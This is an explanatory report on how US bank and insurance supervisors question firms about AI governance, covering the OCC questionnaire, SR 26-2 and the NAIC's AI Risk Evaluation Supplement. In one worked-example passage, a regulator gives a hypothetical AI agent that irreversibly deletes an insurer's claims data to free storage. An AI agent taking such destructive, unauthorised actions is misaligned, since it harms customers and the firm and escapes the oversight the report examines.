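# Audit questionnaires on AI governance and model oversight, and how to adapt them for frontier AI developers

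## What a supervisory questionnaire on AI is, and which ones exist

A supervisory questionnaire on AI is a structured list of questions that a public authority puts to a firm about the AI it builds, buys or uses. The authority wants to know which models exist, who is responsible for them, how they were tested and who can overrule them. US banks and insurers now get such questions during official reviews, sometimes on a written form and sometimes in person from an examiner. Supervisors were using questionnaires before they asked about AI. In December 2007, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, gathered its examiners' control checklists into one volume, *Internal Control Questionnaires/Verification Procedures*. It published its checklist on models in 2021.

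### The basic terms, on one example

A car insurer, for example, might receive 2,000 claims a week and use a claims-scoring model to score each one from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be fraudulent. The insurer would pay claims that score below 30 within a day, send those above 80 to an investigator, and leave the rest to an adjuster, the employee who decides what a claim is worth.

The insurer's *supervisor* is the public body with continuing legal oversight of insurers. Here, that is the insurance department of each state where the insurer does business. A department can open an *examination*, a formal review in which it has the legal power to demand documents and issue findings. Financial examinations assess the insurer's soundness, and market conduct examinations assess how it treats customers.

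An *AI model* is the component that turns inputs into predictions, decisions or content. An *AI system* is one or more models together with the software, data, tools and people through which the firm uses them. In the example, the scoring formula is the model, and the system also includes the claims database, the cut-offs at 30 and 80, and the investigators. The two can change separately. If the insurer lowers the upper cut-off from 80 to 60, the model stays the same, but more customers with honest claims will wait for their money.

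In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of the insurance rating agency AM Best described a more dramatic case to the AI working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. According to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) meeting papers, he said the UK AI Security Institute had raised the computing budget of frontier models on multistep cyberattack scenarios from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Performance improved by 59% with no retraining, so a supervisor who asks only about the model will not hear about a change like this.

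Imsirovic also sorted AI into types that appear in most of these documents. Predictive AI scores, ranks or flags things, as the claims model does. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of a medical file. Agentic AI works through a series of steps towards a goal and can take actions along the way, such as updating a record or paying a claim.

A *model inventory* is the firm's list of its models, with the purpose, owner, risk rating and status of each. The claims model would have a row with its name and version, the head of claims as owner, and the status "in use".

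*Validation* is a critical check of whether a model is sound and performs as intended, ideally by people who did not build it. A validator could take last year's claims, excluding any the developers used, and compare the model's scores with what investigators found. The insurer learns the truth mainly about claims it investigated, and it investigated them because they scored high, so a good validator would want investigators to look at some low-scoring claims too. *Monitoring* is the continuing check once the model is in use, with set thresholds that lead to action. The insurer might decide in advance that if fewer than a third of referred claims turn out to be fraudulent, the head of claims must have the model retrained or switch it off. Imsirovic called a dashboard weak evidence if it never changes anything.

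*Inherent risk* is the risk without counting the controls, and *residual risk* is what remains after them. The claims model has a fairly high inherent risk, because a wrong score delays an honest person's payment and the customer never sees the score. Human investigators and a complaints route reduce that risk. *Materiality* is the level of consequence above which a model or an error matters enough to report or examine. *Corroboration* is evidence, beyond the firm's own statement, that an answer is true.

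Supervisors define inherent risk and materiality differently, which is likely to cause trouble for anyone drafting a questionnaire. The NAIC's draft definitions limit inherent risk to economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting before internal controls, and define materiality as a dollar amount. The honest claimant's delay fits neither definition well, which is presumably why the insurance regulators ask about consumer impact separately. The federal bank agencies' *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve SR 26-2, April 2026) ties inherent risk to a model's assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limits. It covers consequences under materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business relies on its output. A bank examiner could therefore give a simple formula that decides thousands of claims a low inherent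 risk rating, while an insurance examiner gives it a high one.

### Five instruments that look alike

The question "Do you keep an inventory of your AI models?" could appear word for word in any of the instruments below, but the value of the answer depends on the instrument.

| Instrument | Who must answer | What a false answer costs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questionnaire: a supervisor's questions as part of a formal review | A firm under that supervisor's authority | Adverse findings, enforcement action, possibly prosecution if the firm lied knowingly | The firm's account, plus whatever examiners confirm from documents and interviews |
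| Self-assessment: a firm's questions to itself | Nobody, unless the board or a rule requires it | Usually nothing in law; managers act on a wrong picture | Gaps that staff know about and will write down |
| Industry survey: the same questions to many firms | Usually nobody | Usually nothing | Roughly how common a practice is among the firms that replied |
| Compulsory information demand: an order to answer under a statute | The company named in the order | Penalties under the statute; perjury if the answers are under oath | Facts about that company for the period the order covers |
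| Certification questionnaire: a certifier's questions to an applicant | A firm that wants the certificate | Refusal or loss of the certificate, perhaps a claim for breach of contract | Conformity with a published standard, within the agreed scope |

The penalty for a false answer in an examination is rarely stated on the form. The NAIC put no penalty in the instructions or exhibits of its AI questionnaire. It told regulators to cite their examination or other authority when they send it, and the penalty comes from that law. For banks under federal supervision, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code also makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. Section 1033 of the same title covers insurers that set out to deceive a regulator in financial reports or documents, but it is less clear whether a paragraph about AI governance counts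 as such a document.

Most wrong answers are probably honest mistakes, though. A firm can report that it uses no AI because the person who filled in the form did not know about it. A supplier's software update may have added AI without anyone noticing, or staff may have turned to generative tools that the firm never approved. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, state bank examiners who are told "none" can still ask for the software and vendor inventories, the list of approved tools and the records of recent platform changes. This ability to follow up is the main advantage of an examination over the voluntary instruments, and it probably improves accuracy more than the threat of prosecution does.

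Self-assessments often use an examiner's questions, which a bank's risk staff can work through before the examiner arrives. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) recommends similar preparation, advising firms to take stock of where they use AI in products, services and operations. The completed self-assessment is useful to the firm, but a supervisor who receives it should treat it as a claim that still needs corroboration.

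US mortgage regulators provide a recent example of an industry survey. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* reported that their association worked on the survey with the Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade body. The Boston Consulting Group conducted it to understand how mortgage companies deploy AI. The result would not be a fair basis for judging any one lender. A regulator's public *request for information* is similar to a survey. Anyone may comment and nobody has to, so the replies lean towards people with an interest in the outcome.

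Some agencies can compel answers from companies that no supervisor examines. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Commission can order a company to answer specific questions in writing, under oath if it chooses, without first accusing it of anything. Follow-up is weaker than in bank supervision, because the staff behind a one-off order may be new to the company and less able to spot an answer that doesn't fit than an examiner who knows a bank from earlier years.

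A certification body checks an applicant against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The applicant proposes the scope of the certificate and can leave its riskiest system out. Completing a supervisory questionnaire does not give a firm a certificate to advertise. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) describes the insurance regulators' questionnaire as neither a product certification nor a rating system nor new insurance law.

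The same questionnaire can also be used in different kinds of inquiry. When states tried out the insurance questionnaire in 2026, some used it within an examination they had already planned, while others sent it as an ad hoc inquiry outside the usual process, according to the NAIC minutes. The wording was largely the same, but the legal authority for asking may have differed. Drafters should settle that authority first and state it in the covering letter, where recipients should look for it.

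### How US bank supervisors came to ask about models

Banks relied on statistical models for lending, pricing and capital long before anyone called them AI, and bank supervisors were early to write down what they expected. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin.

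The 2011 text defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It said model risk arises when a model contains errors and gives wrong outputs, or when people use a sound model for something it does not suit. The insurer would create the second problem if it began to set renewal prices with the claims model. The agencies also wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

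Guidance of that sort gives an examiner principles and leaves open what to ask on a Tuesday morning in a particular bank. The OCC filled that gap in August 2021 with a booklet for its examiners, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021). After some thirty pages of examination procedures comes an Internal Control Questionnaire, on pages 84 to 102. It has 114 numbered questions in twelve parts:

- board and senior management oversight
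- personnel
- policies and procedures
- planning
- assessing risk
- model inventory
- documentation
- data management
- model development and implementation
- validation
- third-party risk management
- internal audit

Development (28 questions) and validation (22) make up over two fifths of the total. The questionnaire is longer than the numbering suggests, because many questions have sub-items. The part on policies and procedures is numbered as a single question but has several pages of sub-items, and one question on the inventory lists 23 things the inventory should record about each model.

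Each question, such as "Are models validated before being put into use?", has a yes/no column, a column for document references and one for comments. The examiner uses the questionnaire as a working paper and decides how much of it to complete. The OCC explained that a negative response may indicate higher risk and call for further review. Only a small part of the questionnaire concerns AI. The examiner checks, for instance, whether the bank's risk ratings take account of the explainability of AI models. The glossary defines explainability as the extent to which people can reasonably understand how an AI process reaches its outcomes. Under a broader rule in the booklet's main text, a bank's controls on an AI tool should match the risk of the function the tool supports, whether or not the bank classes the tool as a model.

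The questionnaire is thorough but a little carelessly drafted. Its scoring logic assumes that "yes" is the good answer, but one validation item asks whether validators had any responsibility for developing or using the model and any stake in the result. An examiner who looks only for noes will miss a worrying "yes" there. The item on controls for sensitive customer information appears twice in the planning part. Many other questions depend on words like "appropriate" or "sufficient", so a bank can honestly answer yes even though nobody has agreed what would count as a no. The middle column improves the design considerably, because it gives the examiner a place to link each yes to a document.

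### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, and the OCC rescinded the booklet, including its questionnaire, the same day. The OCC (2026) presented the step in its news release as part of a wider effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" on banks. It had already loosened its approach in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

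The new guidance sets out principles and has no list of questions. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller banks whose models are unusually prevalent or complex or whose activities go beyond traditional community banking. The guidance also narrows the definition of a model. The method must now be "complex", and simple spreadsheet arithmetic and purely rule-based software are excluded. Model risk now means adverse *financial* consequences, while the 2011 text included adverse consequences of any kind.

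In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, which they describe as "novel and rapidly evolving." Other AI models remain in scope, so a bank's fraud-scoring model is covered but an AI agent that freezes suspicious accounts is not. Under the Federal Reserve text, the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for the agent.

The agencies state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. On a plain reading, an examiner who finds that a bank has no model inventory can no longer criticise the bank just because the guidance describes one. The examiner would have to show a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, which takes considerably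 more work. This is part of a larger dispute over how freely examiners may criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

The agencies also promised a joint request for information on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It was still only a plan on 12 June 2026, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and its publication has not been confirmed since. Two other requests are easy to mistake for it. Five federal agencies issued one about financial institutions' use of AI in March 2021, according to Reg Report's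 *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021). The FDIC on its own has published a newer one about its examinations of banks' information technology, in which AI is one threat among several, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

Examiners have begun asking banks about AI without waiting for the replies. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were having banks map out their AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and were asking about vendors, client data and "kill switches", according to three people familiar with the matter cited in the CNA story. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking specifically about agentic AI.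 They wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the agencies did not comment on the October one. If the accounts are right, US banks spent much of 2026 answering questions about systems that the agencies had expressly left out of their written guidance.

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella group of the state agencies, released an AI framework for examiners. It contains opening questions to establish how much AI a firm uses, a list of documents to request, examination procedures with a part on generative AI, and an optional worksheet for sorting AI uses by risk. CSBS calls it a discretionary tool that creates no new duties, and each state decides how much of it to adopt, according to National Law Review. The framework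 could still reach most US banks, because state agencies supervise about 79% of them, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In November the OCC released a framework for its own examiners to use in evaluating banks' use of "Super Intelligence" and its agentic form, according to *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use* (Jaeger, 2026). The OCC had withdrawn an earlier examiners' aid in April, and the new framework covers the kind of technology that the April guidance had set aside.

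### The insurance supervisors' Supplement

Insurance regulators took up the subject later and focused more on consumers. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state can issue as its own. The bulletin describes the documentation that a state department may request in an investigation or examination, according to Carrier Management (2023). By July 2025, 24 states had adopted the bulletin or pursued legislation, according to the minutes of the NAIC (2025) working group. The group's members were by then drafting what they described as an efficient and standardised tool for collecting data about insurers' AI.

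NAIC regulators first called the questionnaire the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, stressed that it was an additional, optional tool for market conduct examinations (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*). In 2026, during a pilot in twelve states, it became the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, or the Supplement. The newer name describes it better, because the NAIC's existing handbooks for examiners remain authoritative and regulators use them to decide which insurers to question. Version 5.0 went out for public comment in September 2026. The plan was then to produce two more versions and vote on adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting.

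The Supplement has four exhibits, all of them optional:

- Exhibit A is a count of the AI systems and models that the insurer uses in each area of its business.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's programme for governing AI, as a narrative or as a checklist.
- Exhibit C is for details of individual high-risk models.
- Exhibit D is for the data that go into the models and where the insurer gets them.

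A regulator may begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer's use of AI turns out to be limited or low in inherent risk. With the OCC's old questionnaire, an examiner answered yes or no to questions that each had a norm built in. The insurer itself fills in the Supplement, mostly with numbers and descriptions, and the NAIC states that its questions about governance create no new requirements. That makes the form easier for insurers to accept, but it also leaves the regulator to decide whether, for example, a claims-scoring model last tested two years ago is a problem.

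## Deciding which models and systems to ask about

The inventory comes first because a regulator has to know that a claims-scoring model exists before it can object that the model's last test was two years ago. The detailed questions about testing, data and human review cover only the models on the list. If an insurer leaves out a tenth of its models, the regulator learns nothing about them, however good the insurer's other answers are. Those are probably the models it manages worst, because nobody at the company was keeping a list of them.

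In his August talk to the NAIC working group, Imsirovic of AM Best put an AI inventory first among the items for which a company should be able to show more than a policy. He wanted the inventory to show which decisions each system is involved in and how much the system can do on its own.

### What the insurer fills in

Exhibit A of the Supplement has two parts. The first is a grid, which in version 5.0 has thirteen rows for the areas of an insurer's business: marketing, quotes and discounts, underwriting, ratemaking, claims, customer service, utilisation management (where a health insurer decides whether a treatment is necessary), fraud, investments, reserves, catastrophe triage, reinsurance and "other". For each row the insurer gives:

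- the number of AI systems in use
- the number it introduced in the past few months (the regulator chooses how many months)
- the number of AI models with direct consumer impact, in separate columns for generalized linear models, generative or agentic models, and all others
- the number of AI models with material financial impact, in the same three columns
- the use cases, such as "identify potential consumers interested in product"

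A model with both kinds of impact appears in both groups, so adding the model columns together would count it twice. The rows also overlap. The claims-scoring model could go under claims or fraud, because the NAIC's appendix gives fraud detection as an example of claims work. An insurer unsure which row applies should pick one and mention the other in the use-case column.

*Direct consumer impact* covers only systems that automate a decision, with no human intervention, or augment one by suggesting an answer to a person. The decision must also be able to settle something for a consumer, such as a premium or a refused claim. A tool that supplies information without suggesting a decision counts as "support" and stays out of the consumer columns. An insurer could therefore leave those columns blank for a tool that summarises medical files for adjusters, although an adjuster who reads a summary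 that omits a diagnosis may well refuse a valid claim. Imsirovic listed claim summaries among the uses where the reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the output.

The columns by type also have a weakness, because they put a model that drafts letters and an agent that pays claims in the same "generative/agentic" column. According to the NAIC (2026) minutes, Michael David Ruiz of Deloitte had told the working group in June that a comprehensive inventory should separate generative AI, agentic AI and simpler rules-based tools. A regulator worried about agents should split the column, which the instructions allow.

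In the second part of Exhibit A, the regulator requests three documents: an explanation of how the insurer calculated materiality, a description of how it assesses AI risk, and the model inventory itself. The inventory has seven fields for each model:

1. the model's name
2. how the insurer uses it
3. the broader use case it belongs to
4. the area or areas of the business that use it
5. its inherent risk level, according to the insurer's own assessment
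6. its consumer impact
7. its financial impact

This list is short compared with the 23 items in the OCC's old questionnaire. It has no field for the model's owner, version, supplier or last test date. The insurer gives the version, supplier and test date in Exhibit C, but only for high-risk models. It also first states there whether a model automates, augments or supports a decision, so the regulator learns how much a model does on its own only after somebody has decided how risky it is. Adding fields for owner, supplier and degree of automation to the inventory would take a well-run insurer very little work.

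### How the answers lead to the other exhibits

The NAIC's example of when a regulator can stop after Exhibit A is an examination that concerns only claims. If the grid shows that the insurer's AI is outside the scope of that examination, the regulator can return to the ordinary handbook for the rest of the work. In their summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, NAIC staff explained that they had split the columns by model type so that regulators could see whether an insurer relies on only one kind of model, which might limit further questions.

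If the grid shows significant use, the regulator moves on to Exhibit B, which covers the insurer's governance programme as a whole. For Exhibit C, the regulator uses the inventory and the insurer's risk assessment to choose individual high-risk models. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that version 7.0 limits Exhibit D to data used in high-risk models, so the risk rating now determines what Exhibit D covers too.

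States did not always follow this order in the pilot. Some sent Exhibit A, Exhibit B or both at the start, and by June at least one had moved on to Exhibit C. Sending several exhibits together saves a round of letters, but the insurer must then describe its governance before anyone knows whether its AI warrants the effort.

### Systems, thresholds and existing lists

Anyone drafting an inventory request has to decide whether to count systems or models. Early drafts of the Supplement muddled the two. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI, 2025) complained that version 2.0 used "AI Systems", "AI models" and "AI System models" but defined only the first. Version 5.0 defines the first two and assigns them to different columns, but it still has no rule for counting shared models. An insurer that builds a chatbot, a letter-drafting tool and a file summariser on the same language model has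 three systems, but could defend reporting either one model or three.

Counting systems is better for finding risk, because a system can become more dangerous while its model stays the same. Imsirovic told the working group about a review by the UK AI Security Institute, with the Bank of England, of more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents. Tools that change something in an external system had grown from about a quarter of usage to 65% over 16 months. The number of servers that can execute payments had risen from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. An insurer could connect its claims assistant to one of those servers without changing the model's entry in the inventory. Counting models is still useful for spotting shared weaknesses, e.g. when a dozen systems use one supplier's model. The simplest solution is to ask for one entry per system, with its models and permissions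 listed underneath.

The materiality threshold determines which models go into the financial columns. In version 5.0, the regulator either sets the threshold or asks the insurer to disclose its own and explain why it is appropriate. A threshold set by the regulator makes insurers of similar size comparable, while the insurer's own is more likely to fit its existing accounting practice. Either threshold can hide large combined errors if the insurer applies it model by model. Suppose the threshold is $5 million a year and five reserving models could each misstate the accounts by $3 million, or $15 million in total. The insurer could truthfully report that it has no models with material financial impact. A regulator could ask: "Which models would you add if the threshold were halved, and what is the combined effect of all the models below it?"

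Legal 500 reports that version 7.0 no longer has the threshold field in Exhibit A and leaves materiality to the general guidance. This simplifies the form, but it also makes it easier for an insurer to return numbers without the threshold needed to interpret them. Regulators should put the threshold in the covering letter.

Insurers also want to submit the inventories they already have, and ACLI proposed letting a company satisfy Exhibit A with the one it had compiled under the NAIC's model bulletin. Version 5.0 lets an insurer suggest this, and version 7.0 encourages it to ask the examiner first whether the inventory is sufficient. An existing inventory shows the regulator the list that managers actually work from, while a form filled in specially for the regulator may be neater but less accurate. The drawback is that the insurer used its own definition of AI to compile the inventory. A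 regulator can reasonably accept it if it has the seven fields and comes with a statement of what the insurer left out and why.

### The dispute over generalized linear models

A *generalized linear model*, or GLM, is a formula that estimates an outcome by giving each known factor a fixed weight. In car insurance, the formula for how many claims a driver will make in a year often looks like this:

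log(expected claims) = b₀ + b₁ × (driver under 25) + b₂ × (lives in a city)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it isn't. The insurer estimates the weights from past claims. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the expected number of claims, adding the weights multiplies the factors. If the base rate is 0.05 claims a year, being under 25 multiplies it by 1.8, and living in a city multiplies it by 1.3, then a city driver under 25 is expected to make 0.05 × 1.8 × 1.3 = 0.117 claims a year. Anyone can see what each factor does, and the weights don't change until someone estimates them again.

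Insurers have priced policies with GLMs for decades, and many don't regard these models as AI. ACLI wanted to exclude algorithms that make no autonomous decisions. In June 2026 Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked whether the working group meant to include predictive or rules-based models. One reason to leave GLMs out is that regulators already see many of them in *rate filings*, the documents in which insurers show a state how they set prices. A large insurer's GLMs could also fill the inventory and make newer systems harder to find.

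The NAIC nevertheless kept them in the August draft. It classed GLMs as machine learning and warned that they too can cause unfair discrimination and need good data, validation and monitoring. That warning is surely right, because a formula that charges more in certain postcodes can be transparent and still unfair to the people who live there. The rate-filing argument also covers only prices. If an insurer uses a GLM to choose which claims to investigate, the regulator won't find it in a rate filing. ACLI's autonomy test would have removed much more than GLMs, including a neural network that recommends refusing claims, even if the adjuster who makes the decision nearly always agrees with it.

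Over the autumn, the drafts moved closer to what the industry wanted. Version 5.0 gave GLMs their own columns, so that a regulator could see how many there were before deciding whether to ask more. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* interpreted that version as extending the Supplement to machine learning. Legal 500 describes the next two versions. Under version 6.0, regulators could excuse some or all GLMs from Exhibits B to D, but not from Exhibit A. Version 7.0, the draft meant for adoption, lets them exclude GLMs from the whole Supplement, along with other predictive models such as rule-based systems and fixed mathematical formulas. The change followed an industry suggestion to consider whether a model is static and transparent, whatever its label. Regulators still decide whether to exclude a model, which the industry had wanted to change.

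The new test is better than a rule based on the model's name, which would have exempted a GLM that an insurer re-estimates automatically every night, even though nobody has reviewed that model in its current form. But excluding models from Exhibit A as well seems to me a mistake, because the regulator may then never learn how many the insurer has put in that category. Version 6.0 kept the count, and insurers only had to report a few numbers. A regulator using version 7.0 can recover most of the benefit by asking for a list of the excluded models, with one line each on what the model is used to decide and when its formula last changed.

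### What inventories miss

A company's inventory can be badly incomplete even if the company is honest. Fred Karlinsky of the law firm Greenberg Traurig told the working group in June that companies may not be able to identify all their AI models. Almost every company will say yes if a regulator asks "Is your inventory complete?", so the useful questions start from some other record and check whether the models in it appear in the inventory.

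Staff may use tools that the company never approved. A claims handler with a long medical letter to read might paste it into a free chatbot, which would not appear in an inventory of approved tools. The regulator could ask, "According to your network logs and expense claims, which AI services have staff used in the past 90 days, and which of them are missing from the inventory?" Version 7.0 kept a question in Exhibit B about how insurers discover unsanctioned AI, although the industry objected that it could cover routine productivity tools. The objection has some force, since few regulators want to know about spell-checkers. Limiting the question to tools that received customer data or influenced a decision about a customer would address this.

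Insurers also acquire AI inside software they bought for another reason. An update to a claims platform may add a button that estimates repair costs from photographs, and the purchasing department has no reason to tell the people who keep the inventory. According to Mondaq, the Supplement's governance questions cover AI embedded in third-party products, and suppliers should expect insurers to pass the demands for documents on to them. ACLI had warned that asking about indirect effects would produce unwieldy reports, because so many common products now contain AI. Starting with suppliers to the thirteen business areas keeps the task manageable: "Which AI functions did each supplier of underwriting or claims software add or change in the past year, and which of them are switched on?"

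General assistants are harder, because the tool may be on the inventory with an outdated description. An insurer might buy an assistant for drafting emails, and a year later its underwriters might be using it to check applicants' medical notes against their forms. Imsirovic described how this happens gradually. A pilot works, more people use the tool, its uses spread, and the company notices only later that the process around it never caught up. In version 7.0, regulators ask how the insurer governs such assistants and how it decides that a general-purpose tool has become high-risk. I would also ask, "What were the ten most common tasks for this assistant last quarter, and which of them put text into a customer's file?"

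Splitting a system into separate entries can hide its risk, even when every part is on the list. Suppose an insurer has separate entries for a document reader, a summariser, a model that recommends a payment and a program that sends the money. Each looks modest and gets a low rating, but together they pay or refuse claims with hardly any human involvement. Ruiz advised that inventories should record how systems depend on each other and what they affect downstream. The regulator can test this by asking about a single claim: "Take a claim you closed last week and list, in order, every model and tool that touched it and what each one passed to the next."

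### A worked example

Suppose the car insurer with the claims-scoring model gets the full Exhibit A from its state and reports 60 AI systems, each containing one model. Twenty-two systems have direct consumer impact and seven have material financial impact, including four that have both. The columns add up to 29, but four systems appear in both, so 25 systems have at least one of these impacts.

The insurer asks the regulator to exclude nine of the 25 as fixed formulas. The regulator agrees to eight and keeps the ninth, a GLM for renewal discounts, because the insurer re-estimates it every month. That leaves 17, and the insurer has rated six of them high-risk.

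| Step | Systems left | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| List all AI systems | 60 | The insurer |
| Keep those that touch consumers or the accounts | 25 | The insurer, using the NAIC's definitions and a dollar threshold |
| Exclude static, transparent formulas | 17 | The regulator, relying on the insurer's descriptions |
| Keep those with a high risk rating | 6 | The insurer, using its own criteria |

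The regulator asks for Exhibit C on the six, a tenth of the original list. This is a sensible use of an examiner's time if the earlier steps are sound, but the insurer makes three of the four decisions and supplies the descriptions for the other.

The 35 systems that dropped out first deserve at least a brief review. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of the Nevada insurance department gave the example of an agent that irreversibly deletes a company's claims information to free up storage space. Before such a failure, an insurer might class the agent as a back-office tool with no consumer impact.

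Suppose the claims-scoring model should be one of the six, but the head of claims rated it "moderate" because investigators look at every claim it flags. That rating is residual because it takes the investigators' checks into account, whereas version 5.0 calls for the inherent rating. The insurer could defend its answer, because a delayed payment to an honest customer falls outside the NAIC's narrow definition of inherent risk. The mistake may also date from before the model had scored any claims. Ruiz said that insurers treat a model's first risk rating as the "building permit" for its development and continued operation.

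The regulator now sends Exhibit C for five models, but the claims model isn't one of them. The regulator has seen only that model's entry in a list, and doesn't ask when the insurer last tested it, what its limitations are or, in Exhibit D, what data went into it. If the model flags 100 of the 2,000 weekly claims and two thirds of those turn out to be honest, it delays payment to nearly 3,500 honest customers a year.

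The regulator can quickly question the rating using Imsirovic's five factors: how important the decision is, how much the system does on its own, whether the company can explain the result, how fast the system can change and how far the insurer depends on a supplier. The claims model scores high on at least the first. But the regulator would have to look at the model first, and it is now among 12 without a high rating. Picking three of the 12 at random would give a 25% chance of finding it. Reading all 12 entries and comparing the consumer impact with the risk level would probably work better, because the insurer has to state under consumer impact that the model can delay a customer's payment. This should take about an hour.

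## Asking who is accountable for AI

The head of claims rated the car insurer's claims-scoring model "moderate", and nobody corrected the rating. A regulator who finds the mistake will want to know whether it was anyone's job to check the rating, and whether that person could have overruled the head of claims. These questions belong in Exhibit B of the Supplement, which covers the insurer's *AIS Program*, the NAIC's name for the controls and processes an insurer adopts to use AI responsibly. Under the NAIC's model bulletin, an insurer must have a written programme, which should be proportionate to the insurer's own assessment of the risk, according to JD Supra's *The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has Entered the AI Chat*.

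### The two forms of Exhibit B

Exhibit B comes as a narrative or a checklist. In version 5.0 the NAIC's narrative form has five main requests and 18 sub-questions. The insurer hands over the programme itself and then explains, among other things:

- which role maintains the programme, and how the company assigns responsibility for governance
- what the board receives, and how often
- how the insurer assesses the programme and remedies its faults
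- how AI enters its enterprise risk management (the company-wide process for handling risk) and its Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA, in which an insurer judges whether its capital is enough for its risks
- how it finds and resolves errors in systems that affect consumers, and whether it cut staff when it introduced them
- whether the people who test its models are independent of those who build them

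The checklist has three main questions, the third of which has 16 items, such as how the insurer trains employees, tracks complaints about AI and chooses suppliers. For each item, the insurer gives a document name and page number. If the programme doesn't cover the item, the insurer describes its practice in the next column. NAIC staff added the request for page references in version 5.0 so that regulators could connect each response to a document.

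The two forms overlap less than one would expect. Only the narrative covers independent testing, the frequency of board reports and staff cuts, while complaints, training and notices to consumers appear only in the checklist. A regulator who sends one form should therefore copy a few questions from the other. The checklist question on whether "the Board of Directors or management" was involved in adopting the programme should also be reworded, because an insurer can truthfully answer yes even if its directors had no involvement.

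The checklist probably takes much less work for an insurer with good documents, since one person who knows them can look up the pages. To write the narrative, that person needs contributions from claims, underwriting, IT and the actuaries, and then the lawyers will want to read it. An insurer can avoid repeating some of this work by telling the regulator that it has already given the information to another state. The regulator may accept the earlier answer if it is still current.

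The checklist is harder on companies that have sensible habits but little paperwork, and there may be many of them. Imsirovic told the working group that he mostly hears about AI governance in conversation and hasn't seen much documentation. A company like that would leave many of the 16 page numbers blank, while a competitor that had recently bought a template policy could fill them all in.

Both forms are fairly easy to game. In a narrative, the insurer can describe plans as if they were current practice, and "we ensure that models are reviewed" could mean every model or only a few. In the checklist, it can cite a page that only restates the question as a promise. The NAIC also lets insurers submit only the relevant sections of a document, so the regulator may never see a later page that exempts existing models. Asking for the table of contents and the revision history makes this harder.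 The checklist already includes a question about when the insurer adopted the programme, and a date just after the regulator's letter arrived is worth a follow-up call.

A sensible compromise is to send the whole checklist and also ask for a written account of one real model, such as "Describe how the claims-scoring model came into use, who approved it and who has reviewed it since." This question takes a page or two to answer and is much harder to answer from a template.

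### Owners, boards and the power to stop

An insurer can have an AI policy, a committee and a head of AI and still have no one accountable for its claims-scoring model. If the insurer never updates its process to fit a new tool, as Imsirovic warned, accountability stays where it was. The head of claims is responsible for the adjusters, the head of IT is responsible for the servers, and each may believe the other is responsible for the scores. The regulator should ask the insurer to name one owner for each system, then ask that person to confirm that they are accountable for it.

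The NAIC has been moving away from asking insurers to name individuals. Legal 500 reports that in version 7.0 the checklist no longer calls for a detailed list of subject matter experts, and an insurer can give a contact, function or team instead. The narrative form still includes the list. Naming a team tells an auditor whom to contact, but it is a poor way to establish who is responsible, because everyone on the team can point to someone else.

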